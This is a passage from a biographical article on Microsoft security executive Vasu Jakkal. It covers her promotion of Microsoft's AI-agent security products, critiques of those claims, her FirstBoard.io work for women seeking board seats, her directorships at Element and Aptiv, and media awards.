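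Her advice closely matched what Microsoft was selling. Agent 365 went on general sale in May 2026 and was part of E7, a new, more expensive Microsoft 365 bundle. Microsoft added Security Copilot to the existing E5 plan, with a monthly usage allowance. When CRN asked whether Microsoft's approach to agents was unique, Jakkal replied "Absolutely" and said customers could use security tools they already had.

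Jakkal often cites the statistic, which she gave to CRN, that 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, were already using AI agents. According to a footnote in her March 2026 post, Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI end-to-end*, the company counted agents that were built with two of its own tools and in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. The figure is reasonable evidence that large companies were trying agents, but it does not show how many employees used them or how much work the agents did.

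Forrester's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025) welcomed Agent 365 and the other additions but found "some confusion about what solution to use when", noting that Agent 365 and Agent HQ, another recent product, could both manage agents. This confusion weakens Jakkal's claim that Microsoft was making security simpler, which had been central to her sales argument since 2021.

After Hayete Gallot replaced Bell, Uren (2026) made a harsher criticism of Microsoft as a whole in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, fearing that the company now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. Uren was judging the leadership change from outside, so this was a prediction about Microsoft's priorities, not a finding about Jakkal's work.

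### Board seats and women's networks

Jakkal's work for women in technology began at Intel, where she founded and co-chaired the Women at Intel network to create more leadership opportunities for women across the company.

In 2020 Jakkal and other women in Silicon Valley's technology industry founded FirstBoard.io, which helps women get their first seat on a company board. It offers introductions and training, and helps match candidates with companies. Any woman can apply, and an advisory committee decides which candidates are most ready. The organization encourages members who win a seat to teach or mentor others, and its leadership changes every few years so that more women can take part.

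Jakkal told AICD that she got her first board position through FirstBoard.io. In March 2021 she joined Element as an independent director. Element's software helps manufacturers and other industrial companies combine data from their office systems with data from the equipment that runs their plants. She said the field was not her "sweet spot" because her background was in IT security, but she wanted to learn about a different field and help a smaller company grow.

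She distinguished governing a company from managing it. Managers decide how to do the work, while directors question those decisions and hold managers to account. "I ask a lot of questions," she said of her role at Element, adding that she did not want to tell the company what to do.

Jakkal helped Element's security team create a template for its board presentations, covering what the team had achieved, how it had done so and what it planned next. Her help came close to management, but it mainly gave directors better information for their questions. The template resembled her own briefings to Microsoft's board.

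Her second known board seat was at Aptiv, a much larger company that makes vehicle technology and trades on the New York Stock Exchange. She joined the board on 24 April 2024. Aptiv (2024) cited her experience in cybersecurity, cloud computing, AI and mobility. The company classed her as an independent director, and she joined its Innovation and Technology Committee.

Aptiv shareholders re-elected Jakkal to the board for another year on 29 April 2026, two months before she announced that she was leaving Microsoft. Aptiv's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows about 186.1 million votes for her and 0.7 million against. She received the most votes in favour of the 11 nominees, all of whom won seats.

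### Recognition

Forbes named Jakkal to its CMO Next list of 50 marketing chiefs who were "redefining the role". Indiaspora mentions the award in its biography of her but gives no year.

In June 2026, Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) ranked her seventh among the year's technology influencers. The magazine said the people on its list combined technical expertise with an ability to "command the global conversation". It belongs to BizClik Media Group, a British business publisher, according to New India Abroad's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal named among top 10 technology influencers of 2026* (2026).

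Technology Magazine credited Jakkal with a "security for all" philosophy and with changing how organisations defend themselves by adding AI to Microsoft's products. The second claim overstates her role, since other executives led most of the engineers. The magazine also praised her for promoting "simplified yet fortified security postures", which closely matches the wording of her official biography for the RSA Conference. The ranking is better evidence of her public profile than of her effect on customers' security.
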